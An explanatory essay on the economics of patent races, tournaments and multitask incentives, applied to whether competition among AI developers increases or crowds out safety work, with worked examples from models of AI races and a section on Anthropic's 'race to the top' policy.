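# Does rivalry speed up safety work or only capabilities? Evidence from the economics of races and tournaments

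## How economists model races, tournaments and quality

In economics, a race is a contest in which the first to finish takes all or most of the reward, and a tournament is a contest that pays by rank. Economists have studied both since about 1980, at first to explain how much firms spend on research and why companies pay presidents so much more than vice-presidents. The same theory is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. People disagree about how this competition affects safety work, meaning the testing, control and protection that keep a system from causing serious harm. Some expect rivalry to bring more money and talent to the whole field, including safety, while others expect it to shift effort from quality to speed.

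Both camps can be right, because they may be talking about different quantities. The safety level is the absolute amount of work or money that goes into safety. The safety share is the fraction of all effort that goes to safety rather than to speed or capability. The safety gap is how far the most capable system is ahead of what people can build and use safely.

Suppose a developer without rivals spends $100 million a year, $20 million on safety and $80 million on capability. When a rival appears, the developer doubles its budget, spending $30 million on safety and $170 million on capability. Safety spending has risen by half, but its share of the budget has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent. Whether safety keeps up with capability depends on what the money buys. Suppose each million spent on capability adds one point to the system's capability, and each million spent on safety adds four points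 to the capability that people can handle safely. Before the rival appeared, both grew by 80 points a year, so the gap between them stayed constant. Now capability grows by 170 points a year and safe capability by 120, so the gap widens by 50 points a year.

With other numbers, the safety share and the gap would not move together. If a million dollars of safety work buys six points, the same developer can cut the share to 15 per cent and safety still grows faster than capability, by 180 points to 170. If it buys only three, the gap widens even when the share stays at 20 per cent, by 20 points a year on the small budget and 40 on the large one. Evidence that rivalry raised safety spending, or cut its share, is therefore not enough to tell whether the gap widened or narrowed.

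*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally defines the gap as the amount by which the capability frontier, the higher of two firms' capabilities, exceeds a safety threshold. The danger of a disaster depends on this gap. The threshold advances at a fixed speed that the firms cannot change, so rivalry in this model affects the gap only through the speed of capability.

### The patent race

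The standard model of competition to finish first is the patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention. The first to find it receives a prize worth V, the profits from the patent, and the others receive nothing, however close they came. When a firm loses the prize because a rival finishes first, economists call it preemption.

Nobody knows when research will succeed, so the models describe each firm by a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm still without the discovery will make it. A firm with a constant hazard rate h of 0.1 a year has roughly a one-in-ten chance of success in any year, and its average wait is 1/h, or 10 years.

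If N such firms work independently, each has a chance of e^(−ht) of having found nothing after t years. The chance that all N have found nothing is that number raised to the power N, or e^(−Nht), which is the formula for a single firm with a hazard rate of Nh. The average wait for the first discovery is therefore 1/(Nh). With h at 0.1, having four firms instead of one cuts the average wait from 10 years to 2.5, and each firm has a one-in-four chance of winning.

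Four firms working for 2.5 years use ten firm-years of research, the same as one firm working for ten years, so in this example the invention comes sooner without extra research. This result depends heavily on the firms' luck being independent. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), an Oxford thesis that reviews and extends the early models, also covers firms whose luck is correlated. In the limiting case, every firm needs the same amount of knowledge to succeed, so only the fastest firm affects the date of the invention and the rest duplicate its work. Similarly, according to IPdigIT, a blog on the economics of innovation, races help when inventors bring different ideas to a problem but waste resources when many contenders invest in reaching the same target.

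So far the hazard rate has been fixed, but it depends on how hard firms choose to work. The two founding papers on that choice reach opposite conclusions about whether firms work harder when more rivals join.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm commits its whole research budget at the start. Let x be the hazard rate that a firm buys, c(x) its cost, r the discount rate and X the sum of all the firms' hazard rates. In the notation that Vickers uses, the firm's expected profit is

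V·x / (r + X) − c(x).

Another rival raises X, which lowers the firm's chance of collecting V but leaves the cost the same. Once the race has at least two firms, each spends less as more join. Total effort still rises because the newcomers add more than the existing firms cut, so the discovery comes earlier.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply under the same main title, changed one assumption. Their firms pay as they go, and stop paying when somebody wins. Leaving aside any fixed entry cost, expected profit becomes

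(V·x − c(x)) / (r + X).

A firm now raises its effort until the marginal cost of effort equals the prize, V, minus the value of still being in the race, because winning replaces that value with the prize. Extra rivals lower the value of still being in the race but don't change V, so the gain from winning grows and each firm works harder.

To illustrate the contrast, we can solve both models for two firms and for four, with a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a cost equal to half the square of the hazard rate.

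| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loury: hazard rate of each firm | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Loury: spending of each firm | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Loury: average wait in years | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Lee and Wilde: hazard rate of each firm | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Lee and Wilde: expected discounted spending of each firm | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Lee and Wilde: average wait in years | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The models disagree less than they appear to. Vickers objects that the usual comparison sets a lump sum against a rate of spending. In the worked example, each firm's expected total spending falls in both models as rivals join; firms that pay as they go spend faster, but for a shorter time. Real research involves both kinds of cost. When Vickers combined laboratories paid for at the outset with researchers paid until the race ends, extra rivals could raise or lower each firm's effort. To tell whether competition makes each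 developer work harder, an observer needs to know how much of the developer's budget is already sunk.

The models agree that more firms bring an earlier discovery, and that each firm invests more than would be best for the firms as a group because it ignores the losses its speed causes the others. This comparison leaves out any public benefit from the invention beyond V, so it does not show that society gets too much research.

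### Why close races are fierce

Strictly speaking, neither model describes a race. Vickers points out that with a constant hazard rate, the chance of discovery depends only on present effort. A firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that began yesterday, so no firm is ever ahead or behind. Later work brought firms' relative position back into the models.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience. If the race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end, and firms cannot vary their pace, then the firm that starts first, even by a tiny margin, faces no competitor. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a competitor, and the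 follower would then have to leave. The follower foresees this and never starts, even though it might have won the patent by luck, because it has no way to become the more likely winner.

Competition returns once the follower can leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in progress. This can happen in a two-stage project, where a lucky firm can complete the first stage early and jump ahead. It can also happen when progress is secret. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues work out most fully, firms see each other's progress one period late, and in each period a firm can take no step, one step at low cost or two at high cost. When not too many steps are left, tied firms both take two steps per period. A firm one step behind chooses at random between quitting and taking two steps, and the leader chooses at random between one step and two, so that the follower can't predict its pace. A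 firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step per period. A bigger prize makes tied firms keep up the faster pace for longer and makes leapfrogging more likely, but it changes nothing when the gap is already two steps. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, firms compete only when they are exactly level.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) modelled a race without luck and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The rival affects the winner's behaviour, if at all, only in the opening stage. A firm's advantage depends on its distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how efficiently it makes progress and how it discounts the future. Vickers's thesis adds the case of a firm that cares only about keeping the prize from its rival. That aim gives the firm an advantage,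 and the firm can sometimes deter a challenger that is closer to the finish, is more efficient and values the prize more.

When luck affects progress, effort falls off gradually as the gap between the firms widens. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms increase their effort if the follower draws level. Vickers computed a small example of a three-stage race between two equal firms. The table gives a firm's effort as a multiple of the value of the prize.

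| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Two firms that each have one stage left make a combined effort of 1.33. If one has one stage left and the other has three, the total falls to 0.24, less than a fifth as much. The follower nearly gives up, but it does not quit because a little effort costs almost nothing in this model. Even a one-stage lead near the end is a large advantage, since a firm with one stage left beats a rival with two about 80 per cent of the time. The right-hand column also shows that, against a rival with three stages left, a firm works harder with two stages left than with one, because being close to its rival spurs it more than being close to the finish.

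Vickers's calculation is an illustration that relies on one convenient cost function. Still, in quite different models too, the strength of rivalry's effect depends on how close the rivals are. A claim that competition makes developers hurry, or makes them careful, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how close they are to each other.

### Tournaments and the size of the prize

A patent race is a tournament that ranks entrants by when they finish. Other tournaments rank people by sales, output or a board's judgement. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) supplied the basic account of how hard people work for prizes awarded by rank.

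Two workers compete. Each one's output is the sum of a part under the worker's control, μ, and a part that is luck. The one with more output receives W₁ and the other W₂, and the margin between them is irrelevant to the pay. Each worker adds effort until its marginal cost equals the prize gap multiplied by the sensitivity of winning to effort:

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

Here C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit of μ, and g(0) is how much that unit raises the chance of winning when the two workers are level. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, one extra unit raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. With a prize gap of $10,000, a worker will keep adding units until the next one costs $282. Doubling the spread of luck halves this figure to $141, because effort then decides fewer contests. Raising both prizes by the same amount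 makes workers more willing to enter but doesn't change their effort.

The sensitivity term also explains why contestants try less hard in lopsided tournaments. If luck follows a bell curve, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning most when the contestants are level, and by less and less as one pulls ahead. Race models produce the same pattern for a different reason.

In equilibrium the two workers make the same effort and each wins half the time, so neither gains an advantage from it. Lazear and Rosen nevertheless found that when workers are indifferent to risk, the tournament is as efficient as paying for each unit of output. The employer wants the output, and competition between employers for workers keeps the gap between the prizes at the size that produces the right amount of it. Vickers notes that incentives in patent races are not designed in this way. The market or the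 strategic situation sets the prize for a company or state racing for AI, and no employer reduces that prize when it causes too much haste.

### When only part of the work is visible

The tournament model treats output as a single quantity, but most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure some of them better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how rewards affect work in such jobs. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers.

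In the model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention between tasks. Attention is equally burdensome on every task, so the worker compares only the rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail or the quality of the advice along the way, and a job with no attention to those things is worth nothing to the owner. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality. Without a bonus, the builder will still do some work, since people take satisfaction in a job up to a point, and will divide that work as the owner asks. The best contract of the kind they study therefore pays a flat fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that homeowners rarely write deadline clauses into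 their contracts, while commercial builders often work under them, and they attribute the difference to the commercial buyer's ability to specify and check quality.

This extreme result requires tasks that compete for the same attention. In a more general version, the best bonus for the measured task is smaller when extra work on it makes the unmeasured task harder for the worker, and larger when the tasks help each other. If teaching the basics makes it easier to teach reasoning, a reward for teaching the basics helps with both. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether safety and capability work compete or help each other in this way. A stronger reward for capability pulls resources out of safety where both draw on the same engineers and computers, but it can advance both where a more controllable system is also more useful.

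As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another the hard-to-measure tasks. A separate safety team follows this pattern. It protects the time its members spend on safety, but not the team's budget, which the racing company's managers still set.

Their theory is about contracts and contains no rivals. Applying it to races means treating the prize for finishing first as a very strong bonus on the one dimension that everybody can observe, the date. That is plausible, but the patent-race models cannot confirm it. In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, a firm chooses only its research effort, and the invention is equally good whoever makes it and however fast. Later models of leads and leapfrogging let the firm revise its effort as the race unfolds, but all of that effort still goes towards finishing. Fudenberg and Koh add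 that research in these models creates no shared danger of disaster. With only one kind of effort, the models cannot show firms shifting effort away from safety or sacrificing quality. Any conclusion about safety has to come from something that a modeller adds, such as a second use for the firm's resources, a choice of when to stop improving a project and release it, or a danger that both rivals share.

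## The view that racing moves effort from safety to speed

People who worry about racing argue that the more a contestant fears losing, the less it will spend on safety. Several models of races include a trade-off between safety and speed. They differ in what a contestant gives up by hurrying: the polish on a project, precautions against disaster, part of a limited budget, or months in which safety research could have caught up.

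### When to stop improving a project

In the patent race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm collects the prize as soon as it makes the discovery. In practice, most ideas need further work, and someone has to decide when they are ready. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) gives the example of a drug company with a promising molecule. Each extra test makes the final drug safer and more effective but gives a competitor more time to bring out a substitute. A software company faces the same choice when it decides how long to look for bugs.

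In their model, two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random moment, keep it secret, and choose how long to develop the idea before disclosing it. The first to disclose takes the whole reward, which depends on how long the winner developed the idea.

Let q(m) be the quality of the work after m years of development, and suppose that the reward is proportional to quality. Waiting a little longer raises the reward at the proportional rate q′(m)/q(m). The cost of waiting has two parts: the discount rate r, because the reward comes later, and the rival's hazard rate λ, which here is the chance per year that the rival discloses first. The researcher should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

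q′(m)/q(m) = r + λ.

*Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) derives a more general rule for any number of rivals, N. The rule includes the running cost of research and what the losers receive. When both are zero, it reduces to the equation above with Nλ in place of λ.

Suppose quality rises quickly at first and then levels off, following the formula 1 − e^(−m), where 1 is perfection. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the rule gives these results:

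| Rival's hazard rate per year | Years of development | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

A slow rival barely affects quality, while one that would finish within two years on average lowers it by about a third. Five rivals with a hazard rate of 0.1 each have the same effect as one rival with a hazard rate of 0.5.

The size of the prize does not change the best stopping time, because doubling the reward at every level of quality doubles both q′ and q in the rule. A bigger prize shortens development only if it attracts more contestants or makes them faster at finding ideas. Making the reward depend more steeply on quality lengthens development. If the reward rose with the square of quality, a researcher facing a hazard rate of 0.5 would wait 1.5 years instead of 1.0 and reach a quality of 0.78.

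Hopenhayn and Squintani give the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that competitors were also working on the telephone and rushed to apply for a patent before finishing the invention. To estimate the size of the effect, they fitted a version of their model with repeated races to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. In the model, the best research time for society was 43 per cent longer than the time firms spent. Weaker patents raised the value to society, mostly by reducing the number of firms that could profitably compete. Cutting the field from four firms to two raised that value by 46 per cent, while weakening patents without changing the number of firms raised it by only 5 per cent. These figures are rough because Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how a seed's value grows during research. They chose growth rates that reproduced the industry's research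 times and rates of return.

Competition does not always make firms stop too early. A firm that keeps polishing its idea ignores what its rivals spend on research in the meantime, which pushes it to finish later than would be best for everyone. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect premature patents mainly in fields where research is cheap and discoveries come quickly. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that when researchers' tools improve, a later idea can reach a higher quality with less development time.

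The stopping rule covers only the kinds of quality that affect the reward. If neither customers nor regulators can tell how safe a system is, and the developer does not suffer from its failures, the developer has no reason to wait until the system is safer, even without a rival. To apply the argument to dangerous technology, a modeller has to assume that developers have their own reason to want safety.

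### Teams that fear disaster but still cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. A disaster would be as bad for the team that caused it as for everyone else. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

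A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. The term e, called enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the second team can win only by reducing its own precautions to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

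s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes the most precautions it can without provoking a challenge, so its precautions equal its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes precautions of 0.4, and the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent. The second team could win by cutting its precautions to 0.2, but it would gain nothing. It values a rival's success half as much as its own, so it values a 20 per cent chance of its own success the same as a 40 per cent chance of the leader's. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's precautions fall to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take complete precautions.

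Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible difference in capability by dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
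|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Teams know everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Enmity increases the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to avoid it. Extra teams also increase the risk, for a reason that depends on what the teams know. When all capabilities are known, the second team is likely to be closer behind in a larger field. The average lead is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. When no team knows any capability, even its own, cutting precautions hurts a team only in the races it would have won anyway. A larger field leaves fewer such races, but each cut still adds as much to the team's chance of winning.

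Throughout the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capability. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, such teams take complete precautions (a level of 1), because on average cutting them is not worth the danger. Once the teams know each other's capability, the leader takes a risk whenever its lead is less than 0.5, which happens in three races out of four. Races with a larger lead can't make up for this, because precautions can't go above 1. *Preemption Games* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) found a similar effect in patenting. It concluded that secrecy slows disclosure, and that firms become more eager to patent minor inventions when their results are likely to leak.

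These patterns have exceptions. In the table, with an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when teams know everybody's capability than when each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. For example, if capability matters much more than cutting precautions (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. The same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 per cent if the teams know each other's capability.

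Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, challenges the idea that more rivals mean more danger. In this model, every contestant builds its own version of the technology, and the version with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of a catastrophe. Looser restrictions also make a contestant stronger in the later competition. Any contestant with tighter restrictions than the loosest contestant would therefore give up strength without making anybody safer, so all of them end up equally loose, at a level that depends on the contestant who most wants to win.

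Recklessness is worst with two rivals and declines as more join, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest among many. This follows from Polborn's equilibrium condition whenever a contestant would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. A single developer would be more careful than two. The arrival of a first rival is therefore dangerous in all the models, but their results differ for later ones. Polborn also found that if a small advantage is decisive enough, contestants drop all restrictions even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

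### Dividing the same resources among more firms

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions had no direct cost to a firm. Here, each firm must divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

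A simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose n firms share the pool equally and each puts a fraction a of its resources into speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of a disaster is a, and it gains only if it wins without a disaster. In equilibrium,

a = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

When two firms compete, they put 33 per cent of the pool into speed. The share rises to 40 per cent with three firms and 44 per cent with five. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a firm suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field.

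If each new firm brought its own budget instead of sharing a fixed pool, the industry's total spending on safety would rise from 1.3 budgets with two firms to 2.8 with five. The winner's system would still be more dangerous with five firms, because each would put only 56 per cent of its budget into safety, compared with 67 per cent with two firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race anyway. Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and whoever finishes first has a 60 per cent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 40 − 60 = −20, and a firm without rivals would prefer not to build the system. If a rival finishes first with the same risk, however, the firm loses 60 on average, which is worse than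 winning. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well take part and hope to win.

Two papers differ on whether a greater danger would stop such a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe enters every contestant's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not slow anybody down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a sufficiently high risk rules out endless racing. The argument for joining a race with a negative expected value is also weaker if a firm's withdrawal would make the others slower or more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to safer development,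 because its competitors slow down in response.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in their model, but the effect on safety depends on the critical market size. Extra resources can reduce the risk in a market with few firms, since each has room to invest in safety as well as capability, but the effect reverses once the market exceeds the critical size. Limits on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe, and Dziuda suggests that governments could reduce the number of competitors and give each one more support. The result also suggests why companies might ask for regulation while they race. Each may want more safety than it can provide alone without falling behind, and common rules would remove that disadvantage.

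### How much racing might shorten development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry could matter, using numbers from a scenario in which three AI labs go through a takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always receives 5 per cent, so a lab that wants to go faster takes computing power from its customers.

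The hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Labs take 18 months to get through the takeoff period when they race, and 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. After 18 months, safety knowledge has cut the hazard to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and after 69 months to less than half a per cent. Safety research gets 5 per cent of computing power in both cases, so racing widens the safety gap here by giving that research less time.

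Gan attributes the labs' haste to two forces besides ordinary discounting. The first is the contest incentive, which is the motive to hurry in order to beat a rival to a prize, in this case commercial leadership. The second is the hazard externality, which is the danger that a lab's speed creates for the others and that the lab therefore ignores. With three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

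A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. With N labs, this hurdle is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, three racing labs require each month of delay to reduce cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule only the discounting remains, because no lab gains on the others by arriving earlier and the rule counts the danger to all of them.

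| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Contest incentive removed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The risk under the common rule falls further, to 4.1 per cent, if every lab also gives safety research 25 per cent of its computing power. But a research share of 0.06 per cent nearly halts capability research. If the labs can agree to a delay of no more than a year, the risk is still 47 per cent.

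The contest's share of the danger depends on whether Gan removes the contest first or first has each lab count all the danger from its own research. Together, the two changes take the labs from racing to the common rule and lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent. If the labs count all the danger first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of the prize, were three times as large.

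The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. He therefore assumed the speed of the race and inferred how strong the contest must be. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains an average of 44 per cent of the difference and the hazard externality explains more than half. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make the labs go faster.

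In the baseline scenario, more labs make the race quicker and more dangerous. Two labs take 28 months, with a 53 per cent risk, while four or five take 15 months, with an 81 per cent risk. One lab slowing down by itself achieves little. If one of three labs adopts the research share of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the overall risk is still 57 per cent. This result is less hopeful than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though in both models rivals slow somewhat if one lab shows enough restraint. Gan also predicts no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

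Open source, by contrast, slows the labs to the pace of the common rule, at least in an ideal form in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest incentive disappears. All the labs also share one frontier, so a lab that speeds up changes the danger and the arrival date in the same proportion, and weighs them as the common rule would. This result is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models treat information differently. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable themselves, while publication in Gan's model shares the capability itself. Real publication would fall short of the ideal because labs release findings late and keep some private, and because foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read them too.

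### Does safety really cost speed?

The argument that racing harms safety depends on a conflict between safety and speed, which is an assumption in all three models. Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that a better product takes longer to make. Armstrong and colleagues subtract precautions from a team's score, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have safety and speed draw on the same budget. None of them tests whether developers face this conflict.

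A lab could avoid part of the conflict between safety and speed by taking resources for safety from somewhere other than capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) examines a lab that can take computing power for extra safety research either from capability research or from customers. Taking it from customers leaves the date of every capability advance unchanged. Doing so early in the takeoff period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in the baseline case and from 25 to 14 per cent in a less dangerous scenario. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point, although this comparison limits both how much service customers can lose and how long any delay can last.

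That is a large reduction in risk with no loss of speed, but a regulator chooses the allocation. A lab acting alone would give up services to customers while its rivals continued to provide them. Gan's model of racing labs omits this disadvantage because the labs' payoffs exclude income from customers during the takeoff period. Labs free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety, so Gan fixed the safety share. The model therefore cannot show that competition reduces the share of computing power given to safety, but it does show how labs respond to a higher requirement. When every lab must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, the racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

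The conflict also disappears if delay does not make a system safer. In Gan's scenario, half of the danger at full speed comes from having a capable system in use, and this danger accumulates each month. Slowing down helps only because researchers learn about safety faster than the danger accumulates. If they learned nothing, a longer takeoff would add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

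Finally, safety work may help a developer finish sooner or sell more, as in the version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory where two tasks support each other. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that every precaution lowers a team's score, but they recommend directing research towards technologies where taking risks brings little advantage. Their model represents such technologies with a larger μ, which lowers the chance of disaster whatever the teams know about each other.

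## The view that competition can raise safety

If safety work helps a developer sell more, having a rival gives the developer a reason to do more safety work. Economists usually expect competition to improve products, because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. People who apply this reasoning to AI accept that companies compete on speed, but argue that they can also compete on safety.

### Why rivals might compete on safety

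The simplest reason is that buyers want safer systems. A bank that uses an AI system to answer customers loses money when the system invents facts or leaks account details, so it will pay more for one that does this less often.

Some safety methods also make the product better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank a language model's answers, then trained the model to produce the kind they ranked highly. Evaluators preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Safety researchers had helped develop the technique, and rival companies adopted it because it made their products more useful.

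Rivals can also copy each other's precautions. When one company publishes a test or a safeguard, others can adopt it with less work, and it is harder for them to tell customers and regulators that it is impractical.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm it expects to pay for, even when customers notice nothing. The company's wealth limits this incentive. If a company worth $50 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, it can pay for at most a twentieth of the damage, so liability gives it no reason to weigh the rest.

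Reputation has a different limit. Suppose a firm earns a profit of π a year and could save s a year by skimping on safety. Customers find out at a hazard rate of d, after which the firm stops skimping but permanently loses a fraction ℓ of its profit. With a discount rate of r, that loss is worth ℓπ/r. Skimping does not pay as long as

s ≤ d·ℓπ/r.

The table applies this rule to four invented firms, with a discount rate of 10 per cent.

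| | Yearly profit | Profit lost if customers find out | Chance per year that they find out | Largest yearly saving that reputation can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | $20 million | 10% | 20% | $4 million |
| One of a few firms | $10 million | 100% | 20% | $20 million |
| One of many firms | $1 million | 100% | 20% | $2 million |
| One of a few firms, hidden defect | $10 million | 100% | 1% | $1 million |

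A monopolist has little to fear from angry customers because they have nowhere else to go. A few rivals give customers an alternative, but additional rivals reduce the profit that makes a good reputation worth protecting. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, similarly conclude that reputation seems to work best when competition is modest. However many rivals a firm has, reputation gives it little reason to prevent defects that customers are unlikely to discover.

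### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built much of its strategy on the idea that safety can spread through competition. It calls this a race to the top. In this view, when a company at the frontier shows that a safe system can also succeed commercially, its competitors have to match its safety or lose customers and staff.

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's announcement of September 2023, set out one version of the argument. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If the capabilities of Anthropic's models outpaced its safeguards, the company would have to pause training more powerful ones. Safety work would therefore become a condition of further progress. Anthropic hoped that if other leading developers adopted similar policies, competitive incentives would be "directly channeled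 into solving safety problems".

This argument relies less on customers than the ordinary case for competition does. It depends more on changing the rules of the race so that a developer who neglects safety cannot advance. But each company writes and enforces its own rules, and several have since changed theirs.

OpenAI published a comparable framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so after eight months. Anthropic has also faced some pressure from competitors, as when Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised how it tested whether its models could do AI research.

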